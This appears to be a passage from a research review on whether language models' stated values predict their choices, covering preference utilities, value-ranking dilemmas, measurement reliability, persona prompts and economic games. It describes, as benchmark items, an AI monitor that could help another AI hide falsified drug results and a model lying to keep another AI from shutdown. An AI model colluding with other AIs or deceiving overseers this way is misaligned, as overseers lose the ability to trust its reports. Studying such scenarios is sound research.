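Zhou and Ackerman first measured what seven models preferred. Each model chose repeatedly between two outcomes, such as saving a number of people of a given nationality, saving animals, or adopting a policy. Zhou and Ackerman then fitted a utility to each outcome, which is a number for how strongly the model prefers it. The larger the difference between two utilities, the more often the model should choose the outcome with the higher one. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and type of outcome. The models' rankings were therefore coherent, but some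 were disturbing, since models valued people from some countries and religions far above others.

Each model then wrote two versions of the same piece for a competition. The prompts differed only in what a sponsor would fund if the piece won, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other. Three language models judged each pair by majority vote, reading the pieces in both orders and without seeing the sponsor's promise.

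Across 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties. The 95% interval was 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is consistent with no effect. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement.

This result could have a mundane explanation. Perhaps the judges can't detect small differences in writing quality, the models always write at the same level, or the models ignore the sentence about the sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman tested these possibilities by changing other parts of the prompt.

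| Comparison | How often the first version won | Reliable improvements, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Appeal for maximum effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | not applicable |

The effort appeal rules out the first two explanations, because it led the same models to write better on the same tasks, and the same kind of panel noticed the improvement. The appeal also changed length, which can be measured without a judge. It made incident reports 66 words longer on average, while a preferred outcome added fewer than two words. The harmful outcomes, such as funding research on ethnically targeted bioweapons, rule out the third explanation. Models wrote worse when winning would lead to one of these outcomes, even after Zhou and Ackerman removed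 outright refusals, so the sponsor's promise must have affected their writing.

Zhou and Ackerman also checked whether the models were already writing as well as they could. The appeal for effort had produced better pieces than the ordinary prompt, but pieces written for preferred outcomes did no better than the ordinary ones, winning 48.6% of the time. Larger differences in utility didn't produce larger differences in quality, and letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

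The count of 0 out of 28 is less informative than it looks. Each combination had only about 300 pairs, and after correcting for 28 comparisons, a win rate had to reach about 59% to be statistically significant. The pooled figure is better evidence because it is consistent with an effect of two or three percentage points but rules out one close to the effect of asking for more effort.

The controls show that an instruction can raise quality and that a harmful outcome can lower it, but no outcome in the experiment raised quality. Such a promise might not make people write better essays either, but the experiment had no human comparison to test this. Readers of the post also suspected that models recognise the scenario as fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the writing, and that the models' written reasoning seldom expressed suspicion. This is a reasonable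 answer for the seven models tested, but Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models of the time, which might be more suspicious.

They conclude that preferences found this way aren't "desires" that motivate a model, and so aren't necessarily a safety concern. The evidence supports the first claim better than the second. A model can treat people unequally without working harder for one nationality, just by recommending where money should go. In the experiment by Slama and colleagues, the models' recommendations followed their preferences almost exactly. A separate test would be needed to show whether rankings of nationalities carry over into advice in the same way.

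### Where stated values predicted behaviour

The studies use different measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but they can be roughly ranked from the best match between stated values and choices to the worst.

| Study | What the model stated | What it then did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slama and colleagues | preferences among entities | recommended donations | correlations of .80 to .98 |
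| Slama and colleagues | preferences among entities | refused to advise on donations | correlations of .57 to .83 |
| Shen and colleagues | agreement with a value, in a given country and topic | chose one of two actions | 81% to 86% matched |
| Xu and colleagues | a belief | chose an action in a matching scenario | 49% to 76% matched, with 50% expected by chance |
| Gu and colleagues | a general principle | chose in scenarios designed to test it | average shift of 0.36 to 0.37 |
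| Huang and colleagues | PVQ-40 answers | chose advice for Reddit users | correlation of 0.32 |
| Slama and colleagues | preferences among entities | answered reading questions | mixed, under one percentage point |
| Zhou and Ackerman | preferences among outcomes | wrote essays and other texts | 51.2% wins, with 50% expected by chance |

The correspondence principle predicts much of this order, with the closely matched donation questions at the top and the PVQ-40 well below them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* makes a similar point about earlier reports of a gap, which relied on broad personality traits that predict specific acts weakly even in people. How closely the questions match can't explain all of it, because Xu and colleagues matched their questions pair by pair and still found many contradictions, at least in older models.

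In the donation advice and the scenarios, a preference can affect which option the model picks. In the last two rows, the reading questions and the essays, it could only affect how well the model works, and the evidence for any such effect is slight. An auditor can learn something about whom a model will favour in its advice by asking it about those same people or organisations, but asking what it cares about is a poor way to find out when it will try harder.

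Even if a model's stated values match its choices by default, steering one doesn't guarantee a similar change in the other. Xu and colleagues tested this early on by fine-tuning models to reverse their answers to one kind of question. The trained answers changed far more than the matching answers to the other kind, and a substantial share of those matching answers moved in the wrong direction. Results improved when the training data included newly generated situations that matched the belief. Mistral-7B-Instruct then gave consistent answers 86% of the time, compared with 71% after training that only repeated the original questions.

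## How much of the gap comes from the way it is measured?

The same model can look consistent or inconsistent depending on which answers researchers allow and how they score them. Changing one answer option can move the correlation between a model's stated opinions and its choices from weak to strong.

### Ranking values by their wins

In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced LitmusValues, a method for ranking a model's values, and AIRiskDilemmas, the set of written dilemmas it uses. They condensed the principles that Anthropic and OpenAI publish for their models into 16 values, including privacy, truthfulness, care and creativity. To write the dilemmas, they started with 1,040 short questions about risky behaviour, such as whether a model would lie to keep another AI from being shut off. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each question into ten detailed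 situations, and Chiu and colleagues sampled 3,000 of them for the final set.

In one dilemma, an AI monitor discovers that an AI scientist is overstating how well an experimental drug works. The monitor can report this, which serves truthfulness, or help hide it, which serves cooperation with the other AI and the protection of dying children who need the drug. If the model chooses to report the scientist, truthfulness gets a win over the other two values. Elo ratings based on the wins and losses from all the dilemmas are used to rank the values from 1 to 16. This ranking describes the model's revealed preferences, which researchers infer from its choices rather than from its stated preferences.

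Chiu and colleagues measured stated preferences by asking two models directly which of two values mattered more. They asked about every pair in both orders and five wordings, 1,200 questions in total. The rank correlation between stated and revealed preferences was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly and first in the dilemmas.

With only 16 values, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically distinguishable from zero, so these figures don't show that the models act against their stated values.

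The revealed ranking may also depend on how good the options are, as the choices in VALACT-15K probably did. If the action that breaches privacy is usually the more drastic of the two, privacy will rank high even in a model that gives it little weight. Human annotators checked 150 dilemmas and mostly agreed that the listed values supported the actions, but that doesn't show the model chose an action because of those values.

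### Letting the model answer "it depends"

Chiu and colleagues used forced choice, which allows no neutral answer and no abstention. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison on 24 models and added two options, "equal preference" and "depends". They offered these options first in the abstract questions only, then in the dilemmas too.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Rank correlation between stated and revealed values |
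|---|---|---|
| forced choice | forced choice | varies widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| neutral answers allowed | forced choice | markedly higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| neutral answers allowed | neutral answers allowed | near zero or negative for many models |

An example shows how the first change, adding a neutral option, could help. Each value appears in 150 of the 1,200 abstract questions. Suppose a model firmly favours truthfulness in 40 of them, firmly favours the other value in 10, and has no real preference in the remaining 100. Its firm answers give truthfulness a win rate of 80%. Forced choice makes it pick a value in the other 100 too, perhaps because of how the question is worded. If truthfulness wins 35 of those, its overall win rate drops to 50%. A neutral option lets the model keep those 100 answers out of the ranking.

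Offering a neutral option in the dilemmas can also remove nearly all of the data. Mistral-3-8B variants gave neutral answers to almost every dilemma. If a model picks an action in only 5% of the dilemmas, 150 are left for ranking 16 values, and those are probably the ones where one action is plainly bad. A correlation near zero is then weak evidence about whether the model follows its stated values.

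Mahajan and colleagues discarded neutral answers from both rankings because keeping them would have produced too many ties. Every model gave neutral answers to at least 48% of the abstract questions, and at least one gave only neutral answers. A correlation of 0.7 therefore means only that where a model states a priority, the resulting ranking predicts fairly well what it picks when it has to choose. An auditor learns nothing from the correlation about what the model will do on pairs where it answered neutrally.

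Discarding answers also means that different values are compared against different sets of other values. One value may win 80% of its remaining comparisons because the model only made a choice when the other value was a weak one. The neutral options also came with rewritten questions. The original questions mostly asked which value was more important, while the new ones ask about two values "in tension" or in a dilemma. Some of the rise may therefore come from the questions matching the dilemmas more closely.

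The relationship between consistency and model capability also depended on the format. Among the 16 models with a published capability score, more capable models were more consistent when only the abstract questions allowed neutral answers (rank correlation *ρ* = 0.58). The other two formats showed no reliable relationship (*ρ* = −0.20 and −0.04). Someone who tested only one format could have concluded either that more capable models are more consistent or that there is no reliable relationship.

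Mahajan and colleagues recommend modelling neutral answers instead of discarding them. At a minimum, researchers should report how many there were. The best format for the dilemmas depends on how the model will be used. A chatbot can tell a user that the answer depends on the circumstances, but an agent that has found falsified data will either report it or not.

### Noise in both measures

Unreliable measurement also weakens correlations. A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences and not noise, on a scale from 0 to 1. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the standard formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

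observed *r* = true *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If stated values and choices truly correlate at 0.8, and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 and the behavioural test 0.6, the observed correlation will be 0.8 × √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.52. The true correlation accounts for 64% of the variation (0.8²), and the observed one for 27%. Even a perfect correlation would look weaker when measured with unreliable tests. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.40, which can't correlate above 0.63 with anything.

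Researchers can run the formula backwards to estimate the true correlation, but the estimate is unstable when reliabilities are low. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated data with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected estimates ranged from 0.38 to 1.72, although no correlation can exceed 1.

Noise of this kind is a poor explanation for the results of Chiu and colleagues. They measured how consistent each model's stated ranking was across the five wordings, and its revealed ranking across five settings such as healthcare. The agreement scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.76. If these scores are treated as rough reliabilities, a true correlation of 0.8 should have appeared as about 0.5, but the observed correlations were −0.12 and −0.32. Noise weakens a correlation but doesn't reverse its sign, except by chance in a small sample.

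Repeating a question won't reveal every flaw, however. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that reliability is easy to check in a model because researchers can sample it as often as they like. But a model with no preference between care and protection may still give the same answer each time for some irrelevant reason. Mahajan and colleagues took stable rankings as a sign of genuine tendencies, but their settings made each model's output almost deterministic, so the stability shows only that the same prompt gets the same answer.

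### Correlating values and correlating models

Researchers also compute quite different things under the name of a correlation between stated and revealed values. Chiu and colleagues correlated 16 values within one model, and the VALACT-15K study correlated ten values in averaged profiles. Others take a single trait and correlate it across models. The two approaches can give opposite answers, as in this invented case:

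| | Security, stated | Security, acted on | Tradition, stated | Tradition, acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Model C | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

All three models put security above tradition in both their answers and their choices, so answers and choices look consistent within each model. But the model that states the most concern for security acts on it least, and the correlation across models is −1 for both values. The correlation within a model helps predict which value it will favor when two conflict, but a company choosing the most security-minded of the three models needs the correlation across models. If it relied on the questionnaire here, it would pick the wrong model.

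A correlation across models can only be measured if the models differ. If their true rates of choosing the secure option have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and measurement noise has one of 5, the reliability is 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.8. If the true rates have a standard deviation of only 2 points, the reliability of the same test falls to 4 / (4 + 25), or 0.14. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as 0.30, even with a perfect questionnaire. If the models all make identical choices, the correlation is undefined.

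Some laboratory tasks in psychology produce very dependable effects but are bad at telling individuals apart. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains that researchers favoured these tasks because nearly everyone responds to them in much the same way. Dilemmas with one sensible answer could have the same defect, and VALACT-15K may be an example, since the models' choices on it were nearly identical.

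### Short answers, long answers and shared conversations

The length of an answer also matters. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) tested small models from five families on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. In the short format, the model picked one of two actions, and an algorithm inferred its priorities among 301 values from those picks. In the long format, the model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that reflected the values it chose as most fitting. GPT-4o labelled the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared.

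The short and long rankings correlated only weakly. Rankings from long answers of different lengths also correlated only weakly, although those from 10 and 20 arguments were closer to each other than to those from 5. If a model's priorities change with the number of arguments it writes, it isn't clear which priorities a questionnaire should have predicted.

Some of this inconsistency comes from the scoring. Values are inferred from the model's decisions in the short format and from the order of its arguments in the long one. A value that GPT-4o finds in many arguments tends to appear early, whatever priority the model gives it. The models tested all had fewer than ten billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

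An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024), found more consistency when it kept the question the same and changed only the format. It asked about more than 300 topics in multiple-choice form and again as open-ended questions, with Llama 3 judging which side each open-ended answer took. Large models were fairly consistent between the two formats, though less so on controversial topics such as euthanasia. This is useful evidence against the view that models' opinions are arbitrary. But both formats elicit stated opinions, even when the answer is an essay in favour of legal euthanasia, so the study didn't test what models do.

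Measurement can also make the gap look too small. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* asked 11 models how they intended to behave in a specific task and then gave them the task in the same conversation. For sycophancy (here, a tendency to go along with other people's answers), intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.47. When the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations, the correlation was −0.07. The models' questionnaire answers stayed fairly stable between the two set-ups, but their behaviour in one was uncorrelated with their behaviour in the other (−0.02), evidently because the questionnaire acted as a prompt when it was in the same conversation as the task.

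On a test of honesty about confidence, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53 when the model couldn't see its earlier answers, so that link doesn't depend on seeing them. Specific questions also produced stronger correlations than broad personality traits. In the shared conversation, even the best of those traits correlated with honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking at no more than 0.07.

### What better measurement leaves

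*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) avoids several of these problems. Its questionnaire covers things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered all 300 items 30 times, and their scores on five traits were highly reliable. The models also wrote 2,500 responses to ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of these responses for the same traits.

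Across models, self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at an average of 0.09 (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18). The ratings were noisy, but a perfect questionnaire could still have reached a correlation of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait. After correction for unreliability, four of the five correlations lay between −0.18 and 0.26. The fifth, for verbosity, was 0.71, but its uncorrected value of 0.40 was too imprecise to rule out zero.

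The behavioural measure is unlikely to explain the result for caution. Human raters and a panel of model judges largely agreed on which models were cautious (0.63), but the models' descriptions of themselves correlated with the human ratings at −0.14. Contreras suggests that training teaches models to describe themselves coherently without making their behaviour match the description.

Twenty-five models is a small sample, and several came from the same developer, so they aren't independent. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The study rules out a strong average link, but it could have missed a moderate one for a particular trait. The traits it measured are also more habits of style and caution than values. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) tested for sexism and racism, which are closer to values. Its tests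 were about as consistent for most models as for people, but the models that behaved worst in practical tasks tended to get the best scores.

Poor measurement therefore explains a good deal of the gap between abstract value rankings and forced choices, at least for models such as Llama-3.1-405B. It doesn't explain why general self-descriptions fail to show how one model's behaviour differs from another's. Contreras compared two kinds of self-report, plain statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies, and found that their rankings of the models were unrelated (−0.07). If the ranking depends that much on how the question is asked, models may have no stable self-description for a better questionnaire to measure.

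## Do value and persona prompts change behaviour as well as answers?

A prompt can give a model a clear self-description, which it may lack by default. If a model consistently followed an instruction to be agreeable, its answers and choices would change together, even if they had been unrelated before. Prompts change questionnaire answers, often by a lot. Their effect on choices is much less consistent and depends on what the prompt describes and what the task allows.

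### Personality prompts

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave two questionnaires to 12 instruction-tuned models, meaning models that developers have trained to follow requests as well as to predict text. One questionnaire measures the "Big Five" personality traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The other measures self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in order to reach a goal. The models then did four tasks that psychologists use on people, rewritten as text:

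- risk-taking: the model decides how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, where good cards earn points and a bad card costs points and ends the game
- association bias: the model assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups, such as Black or White
- calibration: the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then sees each answer again and gives a second rating
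- conformity: the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then gets the same dilemma from a user who prefers the opposite answer

Without a persona, the models' self-reported traits predicted their behaviour poorly. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the direction psychologists have found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

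Han and colleagues then steered the models with persona prompts made from trait words, in three styles. They tested whether an agreeable persona made models conform more, and whether a self-regulated persona made them take fewer risks. To do this, they measured how well a model's scores predicted which prompt it had been given. The odds that a model had the agreeable persona were about 52 times as high for each standard deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness (β = 3.95), but only 1.03 times as high for each standard deviation increase in conformity (β = 0.03, *p* = 0.67). The questionnaire therefore revealed the agreeable persona, but the conformity test did not.

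The conformity result depended somewhat on prompt style. Across the three styles, β ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and at least one coefficient was statistically significant. For the self-regulated persona, β for risk-taking ranged from −0.14 to 0.20, and none was significant. These coefficients measure how easy it is to detect the persona, not how many answers it changed, so they can't be used to calculate *T*.

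### Do the tasks fit the traits?

The personas may have failed to change behaviour because the tasks don't measure the traits. An agreeable person can be kind to others without adopting their moral opinions. Han and colleagues support the link between agreeableness and conformity with a study by Daniel Nettle and Bethany Liddle, but its title mentions agreeableness and "theory of mind", the ability to work out what other people think, not conformity. The conformity task also asks which answer is more ethical and allows only "yes" or "no", which leaves an agreeable persona no way to disagree politely.

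The card task has a similar problem. Its prompt tells the model to maximise its total points and gives the number and value of the good and bad cards. A cautious player and an impulsive one would turn over the same number of cards if both followed that instruction carefully.

Broad traits predict behaviour only weakly in people too, so several of the same researchers tested this objection in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* by asking models about the task itself. When the questions and the task were in separate conversations, the answers predicted behaviour for only two of the 11 models.

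Persona prompts didn't restore the link for any of the other nine. They made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, so the personas had clearly affected the answers. But for sycophancy, the correlation between intentions and behaviour rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and for honesty, the correlation between attitudes and behaviour fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

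A poor match between traits and tasks can therefore explain why Big Five scores predict so little, but persona prompts still didn't work with a better-matched questionnaire. However, this didn't directly test steering a model towards honesty or conformity. The researchers chose the 30 personas for their variety in background, occupation and personality, and there is little reason to expect a persona that mostly describes someone's job to change how much a model conforms.

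*ActTraitBench* (2026) comes closer to answering this question because it compares models' self-reports and decisions with the personality assigned in the prompt. For 12 of its 14 models, decisions were further from that personality than self-reports were. This is evidence that the assigned personality carried over less to decisions than to self-reports, but it doesn't show that decisions were unaffected.

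### Value prompts that reproduce human patterns

Yehudai and colleagues got much better results with prompts that describe one of the ten Schwartz values. They gave seven models the PVQ-40 and five measures of behaviour, repeating each question 100 times under each prompt. They then combined the responses into a simulated population, weighting each value prompt by the share of people for whom that value is dominant. Responses without a value prompt represented the 53% of people who have no single dominant value.

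Yehudai and colleagues calculated how strongly each behaviour correlated with each value in the simulated population. They did the same with published human data and correlated the two sets of results. A score of 100 means that the pattern of links between values and behaviour is the same in models and people.

| Measure | What the model had to do | Average match with people |
|---|---|---|
| Paired Charity Game | keep about $3.50 of imaginary money or give it away | 78 |
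| Everyday Behavior Questionnaire | report how often it did 85 things in the past year | 73 |
| Big Five Inventory-2 | rate 60 statements about its personality | 64 |
| Donation Causes | rate how likely it was to give to nine kinds of cause | 45 |
| Prosocialness Scale | rate 16 statements about helping and sharing | 39 |

Most of this "behaviour" is self-report. A language model has not recycled or visited relatives in the past year, so its answers to the second questionnaire describe what a person with the assigned value would probably do. Such answers are useful for simulating how people fill in questionnaires, but they are weak evidence that the prompt would change an essay or a budget, because the prompt may only make one questionnaire consistent with another.

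The charity game is the exception. A player can keep the money or give it to a partner, and if they give it, a charity of their choice gets the same amount. Value prompts changed this choice in roughly the way that values predict it in people, with a score of 78. However, because there is only one choice and the ten values form a circle, a model can score well by getting a single contrast right, giving under benevolence and universalism and keeping the money under power and achievement. The human data come from 46 business students, so the finer details of the human pattern are also uncertain.

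The score also ignores the size of the effects. Suppose giving correlates with benevolence at 0.2, tradition at 0 and power at −0.2 in people, and at 0.9, 0 and −0.9 in a model. The model's values determine its choices far more rigidly than people's do, but the score is still 100 because the two patterns match perfectly.

In another experiment, Yehudai and colleagues replaced the description of the value with a PVQ-40 questionnaire that a value-prompted model had already filled in, so the prompt contained forty ratings reflecting the values the model was supposed to have. Averaged over the behaviour measures, the match with people was 41.5 with the completed questionnaire, 59.0 with the description and 55.6 with both.

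The averages obscure large differences between models. The completed questionnaire worked about as well as the description for GPT-OSS-120B (67.6 against 65.6) and Llama-3-70B (61.2 against 62.9), but very badly for Flan-T5-XXL, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-235B, which all scored below 19. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the Qwen model was the largest of the seven. Some models could evidently infer a value from a set of ratings and apply it elsewhere, while others needed an explicit description. When the prompt named a value without explaining it, the expected conflicts between opposite values appeared less consistently.

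### Giving a model its own ranking

Mahajan and colleagues tried to close the gap between stated and revealed values by telling each model to follow the priorities it had stated. The system prompt gave the model's ranking of 16 values, taken from its answers to abstract questions with neutral options, and defined each value. It told the model to work out which values supported each action and choose the action supported by the highest-ranked value. The model then faced the same AI dilemmas as before, with no neutral options.

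This is an unusual kind of steering because it tests whether showing a model its own stated values makes it act on them, rather than trying to change those values. The correlation between stated and revealed rankings rose for a few models, including Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but fell for many others, including every Claude model.

The scoring may make the instruction look less effective than it was. Under the prompt, the model should consider only the highest-ranked value supporting each action, but the revealed ranking counts a win for every value that supports the chosen action. If privacy ranks first and creativity last, and the two often support the same action, a model that follows the instruction perfectly will still give creativity many wins. The model also has to decide which values support each action, and its decisions may differ from the labels used for scoring.

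The ranking may be another weak point, because the prompt imposed a strict order on values that the model had often declined to rank. These problems could limit how much the correlation rises, but they don't obviously explain why it fell for all the Claude models.

Models may follow a ranking of values more closely when it is short. *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* (Liu et al., 2025) introduces ConflictScope, which generates scenarios in which two values from a chosen set conflict. It can also have a simulated user raise the problem, so that the model replies freely instead of picking an option. Mahajan and colleagues report that putting a ranking in the system prompt improved alignment with that ranking by about 23% for a set of three values, including honesty and harmlessness, but by only about 4% for a set of six based on OpenAI's Model Spec.

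A longer ranking gives a model many more conflicts to resolve, since three values form three pairs, six form 15, and 16 form 120. But the lists also contain different values, and the 16-value experiment used different dilemmas and scoring. Nobody has isolated the effect of length by shortening one list while keeping everything else the same.

Liu and colleagues found that models moved away from "protective" values and towards "personal" ones when they could reply freely. A prompt that produces the right priorities in multiple-choice scenarios may therefore also need testing in conversation.

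### When a prompt changes choices too much

Steering can also make a model follow a value more rigidly than people do. In one example from *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played an IT worker who scored 0.9 for self-direction and between 0.2 and 0.6 for hedonism. The worker had spent a long day debugging, had eaten a heavy burger and felt groggy. He or she could go to the gym, eat a late meal, sleep or go to a bar with friends.

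GPT-4o chose the gym almost every time when the prompt set hedonism at 0.5 or lower, and 93% of the time at 0.6. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because even independent-minded people often rest after an exhausting day. However, they had no human answers to the same question, and self-direction, meaning independent thought and action, doesn't obviously favour the gym over sleep. The example still shows that a number in a prompt can outweigh nearly everything else in a situation.

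Their main experiment does use human data, drawn from the reviews, comments and location records of 15,571 users of Yelp, Reddit and Foursquare. A model received a user's history and value profile and had to produce that person's next review, comment or outing. In each round of extra reasoning, it generated two more options, scored all three for how well they fitted the values, and kept the highest-scoring one.

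More reasoning made the simulated people more alike. Zhang and colleagues used software to infer values from what the agents produced, and compared the spread of those values with the spread among the real users. With no extra rounds of reasoning, the simulated spread was 107% of the real one on average. It fell to 76% after one round and 51% after eight. The simulated population's average values also became slightly more extreme. After eight rounds, they were about 0.09 further from neutral than the real averages, on a scale from −1 to 1.

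The effect differed greatly between values. After eight rounds of reasoning, the spread among simulated people was about 1% of the human figure for benevolence, but still above the human figure for security, conformity and tradition. For individual predictions, two rounds raised accuracy from 36% to 43% on star ratings but lowered it from 38% to 31% on attitudes in Reddit comments.

Some of this narrowing follows from the procedure. Someone who always picks the option that best expresses their values will behave more predictably than someone who is sometimes tired or hungry. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this method of choosing than against reasoning in general. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends step-by-step reasoning as an easy way to adjust some of a model's values, but it measured those values with survey questions, so its results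 don't show whether the model's choices would also change.

Exaggerated transfer is a failure for a social scientist, even though the prompt changed behaviour in the intended direction, because a simulated population in which every benevolent person gives to charity would badly overestimate donations. A developer who wants a model to put privacy first in every case might welcome the same rigidity.

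### Why some prompts change choices and others don't

Prompts seem to work better when their words point to a particular action. "You value the welfare of people" makes it fairly obvious what to do when the options are keeping money and giving it away, while "You are agreeable" gives much less guidance on whether to stick to a moral judgement. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of personas in medical decisions, summarises earlier research that found a similar pattern. In that research, the story around a task explained several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona did, and the persona effects that carried over from one story to another came from descriptions whose words corresponded to actions.

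The activation steering experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues support this explanation, because they kept the method the same and varied the text used to create the steering. Descriptions of a risk-taking person, or of a personality that tends to go with risk-taking, changed self-reports in 31 of 40 comparisons but changed risky choices in none of 40. Instructions about the task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible", changed self-reports in 24 of 32 comparisons and choices in 11 of 16. With prompts instead of activation steering, the kinds of text ranked similarly by effect.

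Even the task instructions may not have given the models a general preference for risk. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed the effect of superficial patterns, such as a tendency to pick larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on choices remained. A model that has learned to turn over more cards may be no more likely to recommend a risky investment. The four models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

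A prompt that names the desired action more clearly is more likely to work, but its success is weaker evidence that the model will apply the value elsewhere. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) avoids instructions such as "always read before talking" because they would make transfer trivial. The personas in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) state what an agent intends to do when a choice carries risk, but don't mention the foraging task that the agent will face.

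The model's default behaviour also limits what a prompt can add. *ANIMASK* (2026) compared the decisions models made when playing characters in simulated stories with those the same models made without the personas. The characters usually did what their personas called for, but the model would often have done the same without them. Some characters described their personas accurately in interviews and still made the default decision. One character's persona called for forceful action, but she backed down and chose a more cautious course, as the model did without the persona.

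Advice can have the same limitation. *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) compared two characters that ran on the same model and differed only in their personas. On two matched requests, they gave the same core advice, and the personas mainly changed what each character added to it. A user might see them as quite different people and still get the same recommendation from both.

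Models' default behaviour may also help explain why Han and colleagues found so little effect on behaviour while Yehudai and colleagues found a large one. Han and colleagues' comparison of models before and after instruction tuning shows that this training makes models describe themselves as more agreeable and self-regulated. The agreeable and self-regulated personas therefore pushed models further in the same direction, and there may have been little behaviour left to change. Yehudai and colleagues compared prompts for opposing values, including power and hedonism, which a helpful assistant wouldn't normally put first. Trying a disagreeable or impulsive persona on Han and colleagues' tasks would test this explanation. If it changed conformity or risk-taking much more than the original personas did, the null result would partly reflect where the models started.

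## Do models given a persona play economic games differently?

Economic games let researchers test how a persona affects choices they can count. Yehudai and colleagues used a simple charity game, and other researchers have used the standard games of experimental economics. The personas usually move a model's first choice in the expected direction, but their effect on later rounds and other games is much less consistent.

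### Three games and what they measure

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no say. Someone who cares only about money gives nothing, so economists usually treat the amount given as a measure of altruism. People give 28% on average, according to the meta-analysis that *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses as a benchmark.

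The ultimatum game adds a veto, so if the second player rejects the split that the first proposes, both get nothing. People offer about 40% on average. Offers are ambiguous because a selfish player who fears rejection may offer as much as a generous one. Responses are ambiguous too. Rejecting a low offer costs the responder money and punishes the proposer, so Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, treat a high minimum acceptable offer as a sign that a player enforces norms.

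The public-goods game measures cooperation in a group. In Li and Shirado's version, four players each hold 100 points and either contribute all of them to a common pot or keep them. The experimenter doubles the pot and shares it equally among all four players, including any who kept their points.

| Players who contribute | Pot after doubling | Each contributor ends with | Each free-rider ends with |
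|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 200 | – |
| 3 | 600 | 150 | 250 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 | 150 |
| 0 | 0 | – | 100 |

When a player contributes 100 points, the pot grows by 200, but that player gets only 50 back. A player who keeps the points therefore has 50 more, whatever the others do. Yet everyone ends up with twice as much when all four contribute as when nobody does.

A model gains and loses nothing in these games, so the games are closer to written scenarios than to acts with consequences. The experiments below also didn't give the steered models a values questionnaire, so they can show that steering changed a choice but can't supply the stated-opinion half of the transfer ratio *T*.

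### Four kinds of persona

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2024) ran one of the early tests, using three versions of GPT-3.5. They wrote three role prompts for each of four attitudes: altruistic, cooperative, selfish and competitive. They also used three control prompts, including "You are a helpful assistant" and a blank prompt. The altruistic roles were a philanthropist, a social worker and an environmentalist, and the selfish ones included a politician who seeks power by any means. None of the prompts mentioned a game's payoffs, so the model had to infer how a social worker, for example, would treat an investment partner. They also randomly varied details that shouldn't matter, such as capitalization and the order of the options.

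The model played the dictator game once and six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the public-goods game. Each player got $5 if both cooperated and $3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got $7 and the other got nothing.

| Persona | Share given in the dictator game | Cooperative choices in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
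| Control | 18% | 56% |
| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

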